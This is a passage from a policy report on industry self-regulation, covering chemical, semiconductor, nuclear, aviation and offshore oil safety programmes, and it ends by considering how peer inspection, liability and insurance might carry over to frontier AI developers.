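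The distributors' association had the toughest regime. It suspended several companies that missed the first self-assessment deadline in 1992. In 1995 it expelled three that refused to send their policies to an outside verifier, and it later expelled nine more that refused an on-site inspection. It kept their names secret, which spared them some embarrassment.

A small trade association of chemical distributors could risk losing members because its members' suppliers belonged to Responsible Care. The programme required chemical manufacturers to check the distributors that handled their products, and each manufacturer did this differently. A single audit that most of them accepted saved a distributor a great deal of trouble. A distributor that refused could lose its suppliers, so leaving the association could hurt its business. The manufacturers' own association could not put the same commercial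 pressure on its members. Some manufacturers wanted more than paperwork and negotiated a further inspection to see, for instance, how workers actually unloaded trucks.

Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. Interviews at 16 medium-sized members of Responsible Care support this. Some said the programme had changed little in their own operations and others called it a whole new way of thinking, but all 16 had begun to audit the carriers that moved their chemicals. Nash thought researchers still had to establish whether the distributors' stricter scheme made anyone safer.

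### Third-party certification

From 1994, members of Responsible Care could ask to have their management systems verified. A consultant led a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team interviewed staff and neighbours and toured the plant. They checked, for example, that a company had a written plan for chemical spills in transit, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who could see it. About half of the members had gone through the process by July 2000.

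Researchers and customers pressed the programme to do more. King and Lenox argued that "informed outsiders" had to be able to examine members and punish them. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would have to certify their environmental management to an international standard. The chemical association tried to persuade them that Responsible Care was equivalent, but Ford insisted on an independent auditor. According to an article on the Tuck School of Business website, in which King cites a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in the programme's reform.

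A representative of the association replied to the critics in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In 2005 the association made independent certification compulsory for all members.

Requiring auditors to certify members' management systems was a considerable change, since members could no longer rely entirely on self-reporting. But auditors confirm that a company sets targets and follows its procedures, so a company with modest targets can pass. Certification therefore helps expose members that ignore the rules, though it does less to make the rules demanding.

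The reform also gave researchers a better way to study the programme, because it applied to all members whether they wanted it or not. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* uses the reform to study accidents at 1,460 facilities owned by 956 companies between 1995 and 2010, comparing members' facilities with equivalent ones outside the programme before and after the change. This comparison is less affected by lasting differences between the two groups than the older studies were. It is harder to separate the effects of certification from those of the management system and security rules that the association had introduced shortly before.

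Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) surveyed the debate over programmes of this kind and found wide disagreement among researchers. Some had found that voluntary schemes reduced pollution considerably, while others had found them useless or harmful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limited their warning to schemes without independent certification, so their results should not count against the programme as it has operated since 2005.

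The American Chemistry Council now publishes its own results, disclosing more than members did in 1990. *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* reports, among other figures, a 6 per cent reduction in hazardous air pollutants and a 15 per cent reduction in the intensity of nitrogen oxide emissions. These figures are weak evidence of what the programme achieved, because they include no comparison with non-members, whose emissions fell faster than members' in the 1990s.

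### What the advisory panels could do

The first of the six codes covered relations with the public. Companies gave thousands of plant tours and worked with local officials on emergency plans, and many set up community advisory panels where residents met plant managers. This was valuable to people living beside a plant, because they could ask what it stored and what to do in a leak, and a manager who had to face the same neighbours every few months would find it awkward to ignore their complaints.

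The panels could only advise the company that had invited them. They could not order an inspection, fine the plant or take away its membership. Ayres and Braithwaite had proposed a much stronger role for public interest groups. A panel that depended on managers for its information could also easily miss what they preferred not to mention.

The association also had a national Public Advisory Panel. A former member who served for seven years writes in *Environmental Ethics* that self-regulation can benefit the public and might achieve part of what government regulation does, but is nowhere near enough. The association abolished the panel in 2000, and the panel's successor, the Leadership Dialog, ended in 2006.

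King and Lenox had more influence than the panels seem to have had. They could check members' performance without being invited because federal law required every sizeable plant, whether or not it was in the programme, to report its toxic releases. They note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

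## Sematech and government-funded research sharing

In 1985 Japanese companies overtook American ones in worldwide semiconductor sales. American chip makers feared for their business, and the Defense Department did not want to depend on foreign suppliers for the chips in its weapons. In August 1987 fourteen manufacturers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded Sematech, a non-profit research consortium in Austin, Texas. Congress allowed the Department to contribute up to $100 million a year if the members matched it. The Department covered nearly half of the annual budget of about $200 million until 1996, but let the members run the consortium and choose its research.

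### Dues, engineers and equipment

Sematech's members paid 1 per cent of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Irwin and Klenow (1996) point out in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that these limits favoured large companies. A firm with sales of $50 million would have paid 2 per cent, and one with sales of $3 billion only 0.5 per cent. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

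Members lent Sematech about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for six months to two and a half years each. The rest worked for Sematech itself, which counts as a separate administrative body under Provan and Kenis's classification. Executives from member companies told government auditors that technology spread most easily when people worked side by side.

Sematech's original plan was for its members to develop better manufacturing processes together. It bought equipment, tested it in its own factory and passed the results to members, aiming to etch ever finer circuits onto silicon. But the members were also rivals, and a company whose process ruined fewer chips had little reason to explain it to the others. *Between Promise and Performance* (Whetsell, Leiblein and Wagner, 2019) notes that secrecy and information sharing caused difficulties in the early years.

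Sematech's members found it easier to cooperate on the machines they all bought from outside suppliers. A chip maker can benefit from a more reliable etching machine without telling anyone how it uses the machine. Sematech spent less than $30 million on projects with equipment makers in 1989 and about $130 million, more than half its budget, in 1991. The equipment makers had a say in Sematech because its members needed their machines. The equipment makers had formed their own organisation to work with Sematech, and *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reports that this organisation received a seat on the board.

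The change also made the consortium easier to police. Sematech could check whether a member had paid its dues and sent its engineers, but not whether those engineers were withholding their employer's best ideas. Such withholding mattered less once Sematech worked mostly with suppliers.

### The National Cooperative Research Act

Competitors who work together face two risks under American competition law. A court can treat some agreements between rivals as illegal without asking whether they did any harm, and a company that sues them and wins can recover three times its losses. The U.S. Congress reduced both risks for joint research in the *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*.

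The Act covers experiments, the testing of engineering techniques, the building of prototypes and the exchange of research information. Courts must judge such ventures by whether they are reasonable, taking into account their effects on competition. This protection is automatic. To limit the damages it might have to pay, a venture also has to register:

1. The companies sign a written agreement.
2. Within 90 days, one of them tells both the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission who the members are and what the venture is for.
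3. Within 30 days, one of the two agencies publishes a notice that names the members and describes the research in general terms. The rest of the filing stays confidential.
4. The limit on damages applies from the day of publication, or after 30 days if the agencies are late.
5. If the membership changes, the venture must report this within 90 days to keep its protection.

Suppose a rival proves that a venture's conduct cost the rival $10 million. It could normally recover $30 million, but from a registered venture it would get $10 million plus interest and legal costs. If the lawsuit was frivolous, the rival has to pay the venture's legal costs. Neither agency approves the venture, and registering does not make an unreasonable agreement lawful. The limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of the notice.

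Three kinds of activity get no protection:

- exchanging information about prices, costs, sales or marketing that the research does not reasonably require
- agreeing on what members may produce or sell, apart from inventions that come out of the venture
- restricting members' other research or inventions, unless this is needed to protect what they have shared.

The Act does not prohibit these activities, but ordinary competition law applies to them in full. That law treats price-fixing, for example, as illegal in itself.

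The second exclusion matters most for a safety network. The 1984 Act gave Sematech's members some confidence that they could legally compare test results for a new machine. It would not have protected an agreement to keep a product off the market until it passed a safety test, because such an agreement restricts what members may sell. The agreement might still be lawful, but the companies would have to defend it without the Act's help.

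Congress widened the law in 1993 to cover joint production and renamed it the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act*. Amendments in 2004 extended it to organisations that write voluntary standards, provided that their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. The 2004 protection covers only the organisation itself, so a company that helps to write a standard and stands to profit from it can still owe triple damages. The law still does not protect dividing up markets or fixing prices.

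### What happened to research spending

Irwin and Klenow examined whether Sematech made its members spend more or less on research. Spending should have risen if Sematech committed members to research that each would rather leave to others because its benefits spread to other companies. Spending should have fallen if Sematech let fourteen companies share one experiment instead of each running its own. They argued that only the first effect would justify a subsidy, since companies don't need public money as a reason to cut their own costs.

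They compared 71 companies, six of which were Sematech members, using data from 1970 to 1993. They allowed for lasting differences between companies, good and bad years in the industry, each company's age and its research spending in the previous year. Membership reduced a company's research spending by between 1 and 1.8 per cent of sales. At 1.4 per cent of sales, the reduction came to about $300 million a year across all members and lowered the industry's total research spending by 9 per cent.

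Their model also gives an estimate of what members got for their dues, if all fourteen were alike and joint research simply replaced their own. Total spending, including dues of 1 per cent of sales, fell by 1.4 per cent of sales, so members' own research must have fallen by 2.4 per cent of sales. Each dollar of dues therefore replaced $2.40 of a company's own research. Without the government's matching money, it would have replaced only $1.20. On these figures, sharing would still have saved members money, but so little that a company with unusual needs could easily have lost out.

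The estimates are less reliable than they first appeared. Flamm and Wang tried to reproduce them with the original data and found that the published table had two sets of results under the wrong headings. The simplest estimate of the effect on research as a share of sales, reported as a fall of about 1 percentage point, was actually close to zero. An estimate that gave more weight to larger companies still showed a fall of about 1.5 points, and it barely changed when they excluded companies that did not manufacture integrated circuits. Members probably did spend less on research, but the evidence comes mainly from the larger firms.

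Flamm and Wang also rejected the conclusion about subsidies, arguing that lower spending among members doesn't show that the public money was wasted. If two companies must each complete the same preliminary work before starting their own projects, its cost may make neither project worthwhile. Splitting the work may allow both projects to go ahead, so sharing can lead to more research. Even a company that captures every benefit of an invention it can sell may also earn less from it than the invention is worth to society.

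The American industry regained market share in the following years, but it is even harder to tell whether Sematech was responsible. The dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had weakened Japanese competition, and demand was moving from memory chips to microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow also looked for an effect on members' productivity, but the figures varied too much from year to year for them to detect one.

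### Whether the government set off more cooperation

A government might hope that paying for one consortium will lead companies to cooperate elsewhere. In *Government as Network Catalyst*, Whetsell and colleagues tested whether this happens, using data on alliances among 451 semiconductor organisations worldwide between 1987 and 1999. The alliances included joint ventures, licensing deals and agreements to develop products together. In many networks, members attract new partners because they are already well connected. If Sematech gave its members some early partners, this process could bring them more.

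The estimates in the table come from statistical models of how likely two companies are to form an alliance, given their nationality and existing alliances. From 1987 to 1990, an alliance involving one Sematech member had about three and a half times the odds of forming as a similar one involving none. The table gives the estimated effect of membership in each period. A positive number means that members were more likely to form alliances, and a result with a p-value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant. The first estimate comes from a different kind of model, so its size is not comparable with the others.

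| Period | Defense Department funding | Effect of membership | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1990 | Yes | +1.26 | below 0.001 |
| 1991–1993 | Yes | +0.83 | 0.018 |
| 1993–1995 | Yes | −0.69 | 0.066 |
| 1995–1997 | Until 1996 | −0.60 | 0.066 |
| 1997–1999 | No | +0.29 | 0.399 |

Whetsell and colleagues conclude that government sponsorship helped most at the start, when the network was still forming. That is plausible, but the positive effect had gone by 1993–1995, while the Department was still paying, which raises doubt about the role of the money. They suggest that members may have had as many partners as they could use by then, or that the departure of some members weakened the effect. Members also showed no clear preference for one another in the early years, so whatever drew partners to them also drew companies outside Sematech.

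*Between Promise and Performance* examines whether Sematech members' connections to other firms improved their technology, using data on semiconductor firms from 1986 to 2001. Whetsell and colleagues measured how well connected each company was to other well-connected companies, excluding ties within Sematech, and measured its technology by the smallest circuit features it could manufacture. In 1986 the future members were about as well connected as other firms. Their connections then grew much faster, and so did those of their partners.

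Between 1992 and 1995, Sematech members scored about 19 points higher than comparable non-members on a technology scale of roughly 100 points. The gap shrank to 10 points and was no longer statistically significant after controlling for their connections. This suggests that Sematech improved members' technology partly by improving their access to other companies. But in a stricter test, which compared each company with itself over time, membership was associated with an advantage of about 10 points that hardly changed when connections were included. This result gives little support to the idea that alliances explain the advantage.

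The two studies also report different results for the later years. As a check, the study of technology used a network model similar to the one in the study of alliances, and found that membership had a positive effect both before and after the subsidy ended. The result after 1993 seems to depend on how researchers set up the model.

Neither study can show that Sematech caused the alliances. Its members were large, prominent companies that might have attracted partners anyway. The alliance data for the first three years come from press announcements, which miss many existing alliances, and the technology data start only in 1990, three years after Sematech began. There is reasonable evidence that members cooperated more widely in the consortium's first years, but much less evidence that government money was the cause or that the effect lasted.

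### Why some members left

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they would leave Sematech, and Harris followed a year later. AT&T later reserved the right to leave. The three companies that left objected that Sematech had moved away from developing processes for more advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment makers instead.

Non-members could also buy much of what this money produced. At first, suppliers that developed a machine with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Suppliers and non-members protested, and Sematech suspended the rule in late 1991, just before the first two withdrawals. Members kept only a right to buy new equipment six to nine months before everyone else. The change was good for the wider industry, and arguably for taxpayers, but it made membership worth less (a lower b in the earlier model).

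Leaving Sematech cost a company little. It had to give two years' notice, and if it owed dues during that time, a medium-sized member would have paid about 2 per cent of one year's chip sales. It also lost its early access to equipment and its part in the research. But it could still make and sell chips, hire engineers and form alliances, and no customer or regulator required membership.

Sematech survived even though members could easily leave, because most of them thought it was worth the money. Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, estimated that it had saved between $200 million and $300 million through better manufacturing. After the subsidy ended in 1996, the remaining members contributed more than before, and Sematech admitted foreign companies such as Samsung and Siemens.

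### Research that paid its members

Unlike the chemical industry's pollution code, Sematech asked companies to fund research that would lower their own costs. It did not restrict what they did outside the consortium, so it needed no factory inspectors or fines for unsafe products. Sematech never had to make a company do something costly for public safety, so its success is not evidence that a similar body could.

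Both network studies recognise a limit of this kind. The study of technology suggests that a similar consortium could help American AI policy, given competition from China, but warns that the approach may be unsuitable where the government needs firm control to keep organisations accountable. The study of alliances warns that the approach could even be counterproductive where regulating a dangerous activity requires a more adversarial relationship.

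A consortium like Sematech could still help with safety work that developers already want. AI companies could pay outside specialists to build better tests for dangerous capabilities, much as chip makers paid for better machines, without revealing how they train their models. A subsidy would make this cheaper, but it would not make a company act on a bad result. If the government paid for all the testing in the earlier example, the company would still lose $25 million of business to less careful rivals by following the rules. It does better by cheating whenever compliance costs it more than $20 million, so it would take the free tests and break the rules anyway.

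## Peer inspection in nuclear power and incident sharing in aviation

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. It released little radiation, but a presidential commission criticised how the industry ran its plants, and utilities feared that another accident would end nuclear power in the United States. Later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body based in Atlanta. Unlike Sematech, INPO asks its members to spend money on public safety and sends inspectors to check that they do.

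*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) was the first in-depth account of INPO. The title refers to the fact that the public and the regulator could punish every utility for an accident at any one plant. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and judged INPO a surprising success. Chemical companies were in a similar position after Bhopal, but Responsible Care let them assess their own compliance.

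Every company that runs or builds a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO from the start, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). INPO's board consists of executives from the utilities that INPO inspects. A council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the industry, advises the board but has no power over it. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, because doing so would damage its credibility as a judge.

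The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026), part of which INPO wrote, puts INPO's annual budget at about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. INPO has about 375 staff, including people on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. It expected to borrow another 650 people for short visits in 2025.

### How an inspection works

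INPO visits each plant about every two years. A full inspection has six steps:

1. INPO and its members agree on written standards, which often ask for more than the law does. They cover 15 areas, including operations, maintenance and training.
2. Before the visit, the team studies the plant's data and watches staff at busy times, such as refuelling.
3. Some 18 to 25 people, many of them from other utilities, go to the plant. They follow workers on their jobs and watch control-room crews handle emergencies in a simulator.
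4. The team lists the plant's strengths and the areas it must improve. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5, which means that the margin of safety is substantially reduced.
5. At an exit meeting, the team tells the utility's chief executive the results. It may add worries that it can't yet prove, such as a feeling that supervisors avoid confronting their staff.
6. The utility commits itself in writing to specific corrections, and the next team checks whether it made them.

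Bradshaw (2021) described one such visit to a plant whose workers he represented through their union. Twenty evaluators spent two weeks there and reported five strengths and two areas for improvement. The details of the process vary. *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (Utilities Service Alliance, 2019) describes a trial in which the team spent a week at the plant and a week writing in Atlanta, and then a smaller group returned to test the findings.

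Since 2021 INPO has alternated full inspections with lighter visits by a core team of four, adding more people if a plant is doing badly. Between visits, INPO staff follow each plant's data and send its managers a summary twice a quarter. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive said that just under 70 per cent of plants were in the category with the least supervision. INPO wants to raise this to 90 per cent by 2030. Supervising good plants less lets INPO concentrate on weak ones, but it also makes INPO more dependent on its earlier judgement of which plants are good.

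### What a bad grade costs

In 1983, INPO began giving chief executives an overall assessment of their plants, which it later turned into a number. The public does not see the grades, but other chief executives do. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), chief executives have to attend a meeting to discuss the plant evaluations. The chairman of one large utility said he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant but less about his coal-fired ones.

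If embarrassment isn't enough, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the member's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and can finally suspend the company's membership. The steps resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, except that a private body does the enforcing. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member.

Suspension would still be a serious threat because of insurance. Most utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by its policyholders. The utilities have told INPO to give its inspection reports to NEIL, which checks them for anything that might make a plant uninsurable. INPO says that a suspended utility would find it harder to get insurance and to keep operating. Federal rules require operators to carry property insurance to cover cleanup after an accident, so a utility without it would soon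 be in trouble with the regulator too. This makes the exit cost, x, very high in the earlier compliance condition.

The NRC licenses every plant, inspects it for compliance with federal rules and can close it. If INPO finds a breach that the utility must legally report, it tells the utility's managers, and if they don't report it, INPO makes sure that someone does. The two bodies work most closely on training. INPO convenes a board that accredits utilities' training programmes, and at least three of the five board members on each case come from outside the utilities. The NRC accepts this accreditation under its training rule and checks the process every year, so this part of INPO's work is full co-regulation.

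### Peach Bottom

The case of Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant was a test of what INPO could do when a member did not listen. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a committee of the company's board a twelve-page history of the case. Austin (1988) forwarded it to the NRC on the company's behalf.

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline at Peach Bottom. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade, and Pate told the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers became defensive. In April 1986 Pate went to Philadelphia to complain about a mistake with the reactor's control rods. Other plants had made similar mistakes, but Peach Bottom had not trained its operators to learn from them. The NRC also criticised the managers that summer. By October the plant had improved enough to earn a 4.

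Neither body had stopped the operators from sleeping on duty. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room crews more professional. The engineers complained to the company's managers without success and then told the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. When the company interviewed staff, some described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others described video games and rubber-band fights.

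The shutdown gave INPO more influence. At the company's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. In August it warned the board's committee that the recovery plan would probably not last, because the company's approach to running its nuclear plants had not changed. In September the NRC's chairman rebuked the executives, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) quoted a spokesman as saying he had never heard the chairman give a stronger tongue-lashing. INPO inspected the plant again that month and rated it 5 again.

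Even then, the company at first refused to show INPO the interview records. In his letter, Pate demanded changes among senior managers and asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin replied that management accepted full responsibility and was looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear business. The company's chairman and president both left in 1988.

INPO had correctly identified the plant's problems more than two years before the shutdown, which is impressive for a body run by its members. But its warnings did not fix the problems, and an official order did the most to change the company's position. The NRC acted on reports from six contractors who had no career to protect at the plant. Without such outsiders, or a regulator for them to call, an industry network might still have been sending warnings about the same problems in 1990.

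### Safety before and after INPO

American plants became much more reliable after 1979. INPO gives these figures:

| Indicator | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible output that a plant produced | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant each year | 6 | 0 at most plants |
| Workers' total radiation dose | – | One-seventh of the 1980s level |
| Rate of industrial accidents | – | One-seventh of the 1980s level |

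Nobody can say how much of this improvement INPO caused. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, but every nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so its members have no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and stationed inspectors at the plants. Utilities gained experience and replaced worn equipment, and once some states opened their electricity markets to competition, they earned more from plants that rarely shut down.

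INPO and the NRC also depended on each other. A utility may have taken INPO's advice because it expected the NRC to find the same fault later, and the NRC could leave some work to INPO. Dividing the credit between them may therefore make little sense.

The improvement also came where safety and profit largely coincide, since an emergency shutdown costs a utility a lot of money. Responsible Care's better record on accidents than on pollution fits the same pattern.

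### Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the reactor's hot, pressurised water. The leak had gone on for years, and both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant in that time. The NRC had also let the company delay a check of the lid by several weeks.

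INPO calls the case a defining moment and blames a weak safety culture. It sent every plant a set of recommendations, checked that the plants followed them, and in 2003 began special inspections for this kind of corrosion. Its network could quickly spread the lesson to all its members, an advantage over leaving each company to learn alone.

But the case raises doubts about the grades. In 2007 INPO reported that no plant had received a 5, the grade for plants with a substantially reduced margin of safety, for more than a decade. Davis-Besse therefore did not receive one, although only a centimetre of steel had prevented a serious accident at its reactor. Peers who inspect one another for years may come to share blind spots. They may also trust a plant with a good record too readily, and INPO's lighter visits for strong performers could make this worse.

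### Secrecy and the Critical Mass case

INPO and its members agree to keep the inspection reports confidential and out of lawsuits. Defenders of this practice usually argue that managers and workers will be more open with inspectors if their words can't appear in a newspaper or a courtroom.

The Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group, challenged this secrecy by asking the NRC to release safety reports that INPO had given the agency on condition that it kept them private. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. The court held that the government may keep secret any information a company gives it voluntarily, as long as the company would not normally publish that information. The judges feared that companies would otherwise stop sharing.

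This makes sense for the flow of information, but it leaves the public unable to judge whether INPO is strict. People who live near a plant have no right to know its grade. Some information has become public anyway. NRC (2020) lists INPO's evaluations of several plants from 1982 and 1983 among documents the agency released after a freedom-of-information request. Pate's letter about Peach Bottom, marked private and confidential, is in the NRC's public files. Bradshaw's union posted his plant's grade, a 2, on its website. None of these disclosures seems to have stopped utilities from cooperating with inspectors, which is some reason to think INPO could publish more than it does.

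### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. A White House commission asked the government and the industry to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80 per cent within ten years. In response, they formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997.

Robert Matthews, a safety analyst at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), took part in this work and described it in AeroSafety World (2007). The members included Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, airline associations, unions of pilots and air traffic controllers, the FAA and NASA. One chair came from industry and the other from government. Each organisation sent someone senior enough to commit it to specific actions.

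CAST cannot punish anyone. Members decide by consensus and expect one another to carry out what they agreed. They can speak freely in meetings, and nobody may share sensitive data without the owner's permission.

CAST's first project dealt with crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising it. An analysis team took ten well-documented accidents, wrote out the chain of events in each and listed what had gone wrong at every step. It then proposed 106 remedies and scored each for how many such accidents it might prevent. A second team assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, practical for airlines, quick enough, acceptable to the public and achievable without a long rule-making process. The remedies that passed became eight safety projects, with named organisations responsible for each action, a timetable and a cost.

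Other teams repeated the process for runway collisions, landing accidents, loss of control and turbulence. By October 2007 CAST had approved 65 projects and completed 40. The unions' presence helped because many remedies changed how pilots and controllers worked, and union representatives could say early whether a new procedure would fail in practice.

### Protecting people who report mistakes

As crashes became rarer, CAST had fewer to study and turned to incidents in which no one had died. Much of this evidence comes from people who report their own errors, so they need some assurance that they won't lose their licence for reporting.

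Under a typical reporting programme, the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA each appoint one person to a committee that reads the reports. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA does not punish the pilot for the mistake it describes, and the airline agrees not to either. The protection does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, lies or deliberate disregard for safety. A federal law also lets the FAA withhold voluntary safety reports from the public.

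Since 2007 the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS) has combined such reports with data from airlines' flight recorders and from air traffic control. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs it under a board drawn from government, airlines, manufacturers and unions. An airline can compare its record with the industry's average but cannot look up a named rival's record. If many crews at different airlines report the same confusing approach to an airport, analysts can find the pattern even though each airline has seen only a few cases. They pass these findings to CAST, which looks for a remedy.

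Collecting the data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Federal investigators found records of more than 15,000 occasions since 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there.

### Where the 83 per cent comes from

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the fatality risk of commercial flying in the United States fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. It credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* on SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, is less careful, dating the fall to 2007 and attributing it to CAST's projects alone.

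Such figures are measured in full-planeload equivalents. Each crash counts as the fraction of people on board who were killed, so a crash that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents over those years, which add up to 13.9 full planeloads. With this unit, a crash doesn't count for more just because the aircraft was large. But because the average is less than one planeload a year, one or two crashes can change the result considerably.

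CAST's own analysts also estimated how much risk its projects had removed. They weighted each past accident by its severity and judged how likely each project would have been to prevent it. For example, if one crash killed everyone on board and another killed half, the total risk would be 1.5. A warning device with an 80 per cent chance of preventing the first crash would remove 0.8, or 53 per cent of the risk. AeroSafety World reports that, by this method, the projects had removed 73 per cent of the risk by late 2007, just short of the target. The analysts expected the work to cost $540 million over 13 years and to save more than $670 million a year.

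The 73 per cent figure comes closer to measuring CAST's contribution, but it depends on the judgement of people who helped to design the projects. The 83 per cent figure measures the change in risk from all causes. It probably also includes some luck, because CAST began after an unusually bad run of crashes and the rate was likely to fall anyway. The improvement was large on either measure, though nobody knows what would have happened without CAST.

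CAST told an international aviation meeting that its later goal was to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. CAST has since become part of the wider U.S. Aviation Safety Team.

### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Afterward, nuclear executives recommended INPO to the oil industry as a model. Claims Journal reported that INPO worked because of private peer review and the involvement of chief executives, not because of federal authority or penalties. Peach Bottom is strong evidence that federal authority or penalties did contribute to INPO's success.

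The presidential commission that investigated the spill recommended that oil companies create a safety institute similar to INPO. It wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, because a body that lobbies against regulation would have trouble acting as a strict inspector. It also wanted stronger government regulation.

In 2011 the trade association set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. The Center shares lessons from incidents and uses outside auditors to check members' safety management systems. It does not send peer teams to grade each company or show grades to rival chief executives, and expulsion would not threaten a company's insurance or its right to drill. The reform resembled Responsible Care after 2005 more than it resembled INPO.

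Oil companies had reasons to want less peer inspection than nuclear companies. They compete for the same drilling sites, hire many of the same contractors and regard some of their methods as trade secrets. When one oil company has an accident, the others also pay a smaller share of the cost than they would in nuclear power.

### Insurers as enforcers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance makes companies safer. Insurance can also make companies more careless, because the insurer will pay for an accident (moral hazard). Insurers can limit this by charging riskier customers more, making customers bear part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing cover to those who ignore safety rules. Insurance reduces harm overall if these measures prevent more harm than the added carelessness causes.

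Insurers may underprice risks to win customers or accept paperwork as evidence of safety. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that mainly harm people other than the insured company's customers, because companies face little market penalty for neglecting these risks.

A company that can't pay for the damage it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $50 million. If it had to insure against the full $500 billion, its annual premium would be at least $500 million, and halving the risk could cut that by $250 million.

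Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks a suitable insurer is unlikely to appear without government action. He would prefer a law that requires major developers to insure against catastrophes and encourages them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual like NEIL. The law would ban pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they cover. A mutual would give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' safety, and a single insurer would not have to lower its standards to keep customers.

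The proposal has two weak points. First, an insurer can't price a risk well without experience of it or good access to the company's records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many AI labs disclose too little about their testing and governance for outsiders to check their safety claims or assign liability after an accident. Second, if even the whole industry could not pay for a $500 billion disaster, the insurer would cover only part of the loss, and developers would still have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

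### What carries over to frontier AI

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that industry bodies were key to improving safety in both, and that similar bodies could reduce the risks of frontier AI by using developers' expertise and resources without burdening them too much. They make recommendations to national regulators, the Frontier Model Forum and a consortium convened by the US AI Safety Institute.

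The argument that peer inspectors bring useful expertise is persuasive. Experienced operators noticed problems at Peach Bottom that its own managers denied, and engineers from one AI developer might notice similar problems at another. But INPO and CAST worked under conditions that mostly don't exist in frontier AI.

Both programs had the backing of a licensing regulator. The NRC can close a reactor and the FAA can ground an airline, and each has technical staff who can tell whether the industry's own checks work. Developers in the United States need no comparable licence to train or release a model. An AI version of INPO could write letters like Pate's, but it might have no licensing regulator to send copies to.

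Nuclear operators also share the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator has to contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. AI developers share a reputation to some extent, but none of them automatically has to pay when another causes harm. Of the conditions missing in AI, shared liability may be the easiest for a legislature to create.

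Reactor technology also changes more slowly than frontier AI. Most American reactors are of two types and have run for decades, so a lesson about a valve at one plant is often useful at another years later. An AI developer may replace its best model several times between two INPO-style visits. Peers could instead inspect things that change less often, such as who can stop a release and whether staff feel able to report bad results. INPO already inspects utilities' head offices in much this way.

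When utilities founded INPO, most were regional monopolies. They did not compete for customers and could often recover the cost of safety improvements through prices that state regulators approved. AI developers compete directly, and RAND, a research organisation, says competitive pressure raises doubts about whether self-regulation is enough to secure frontier AI.

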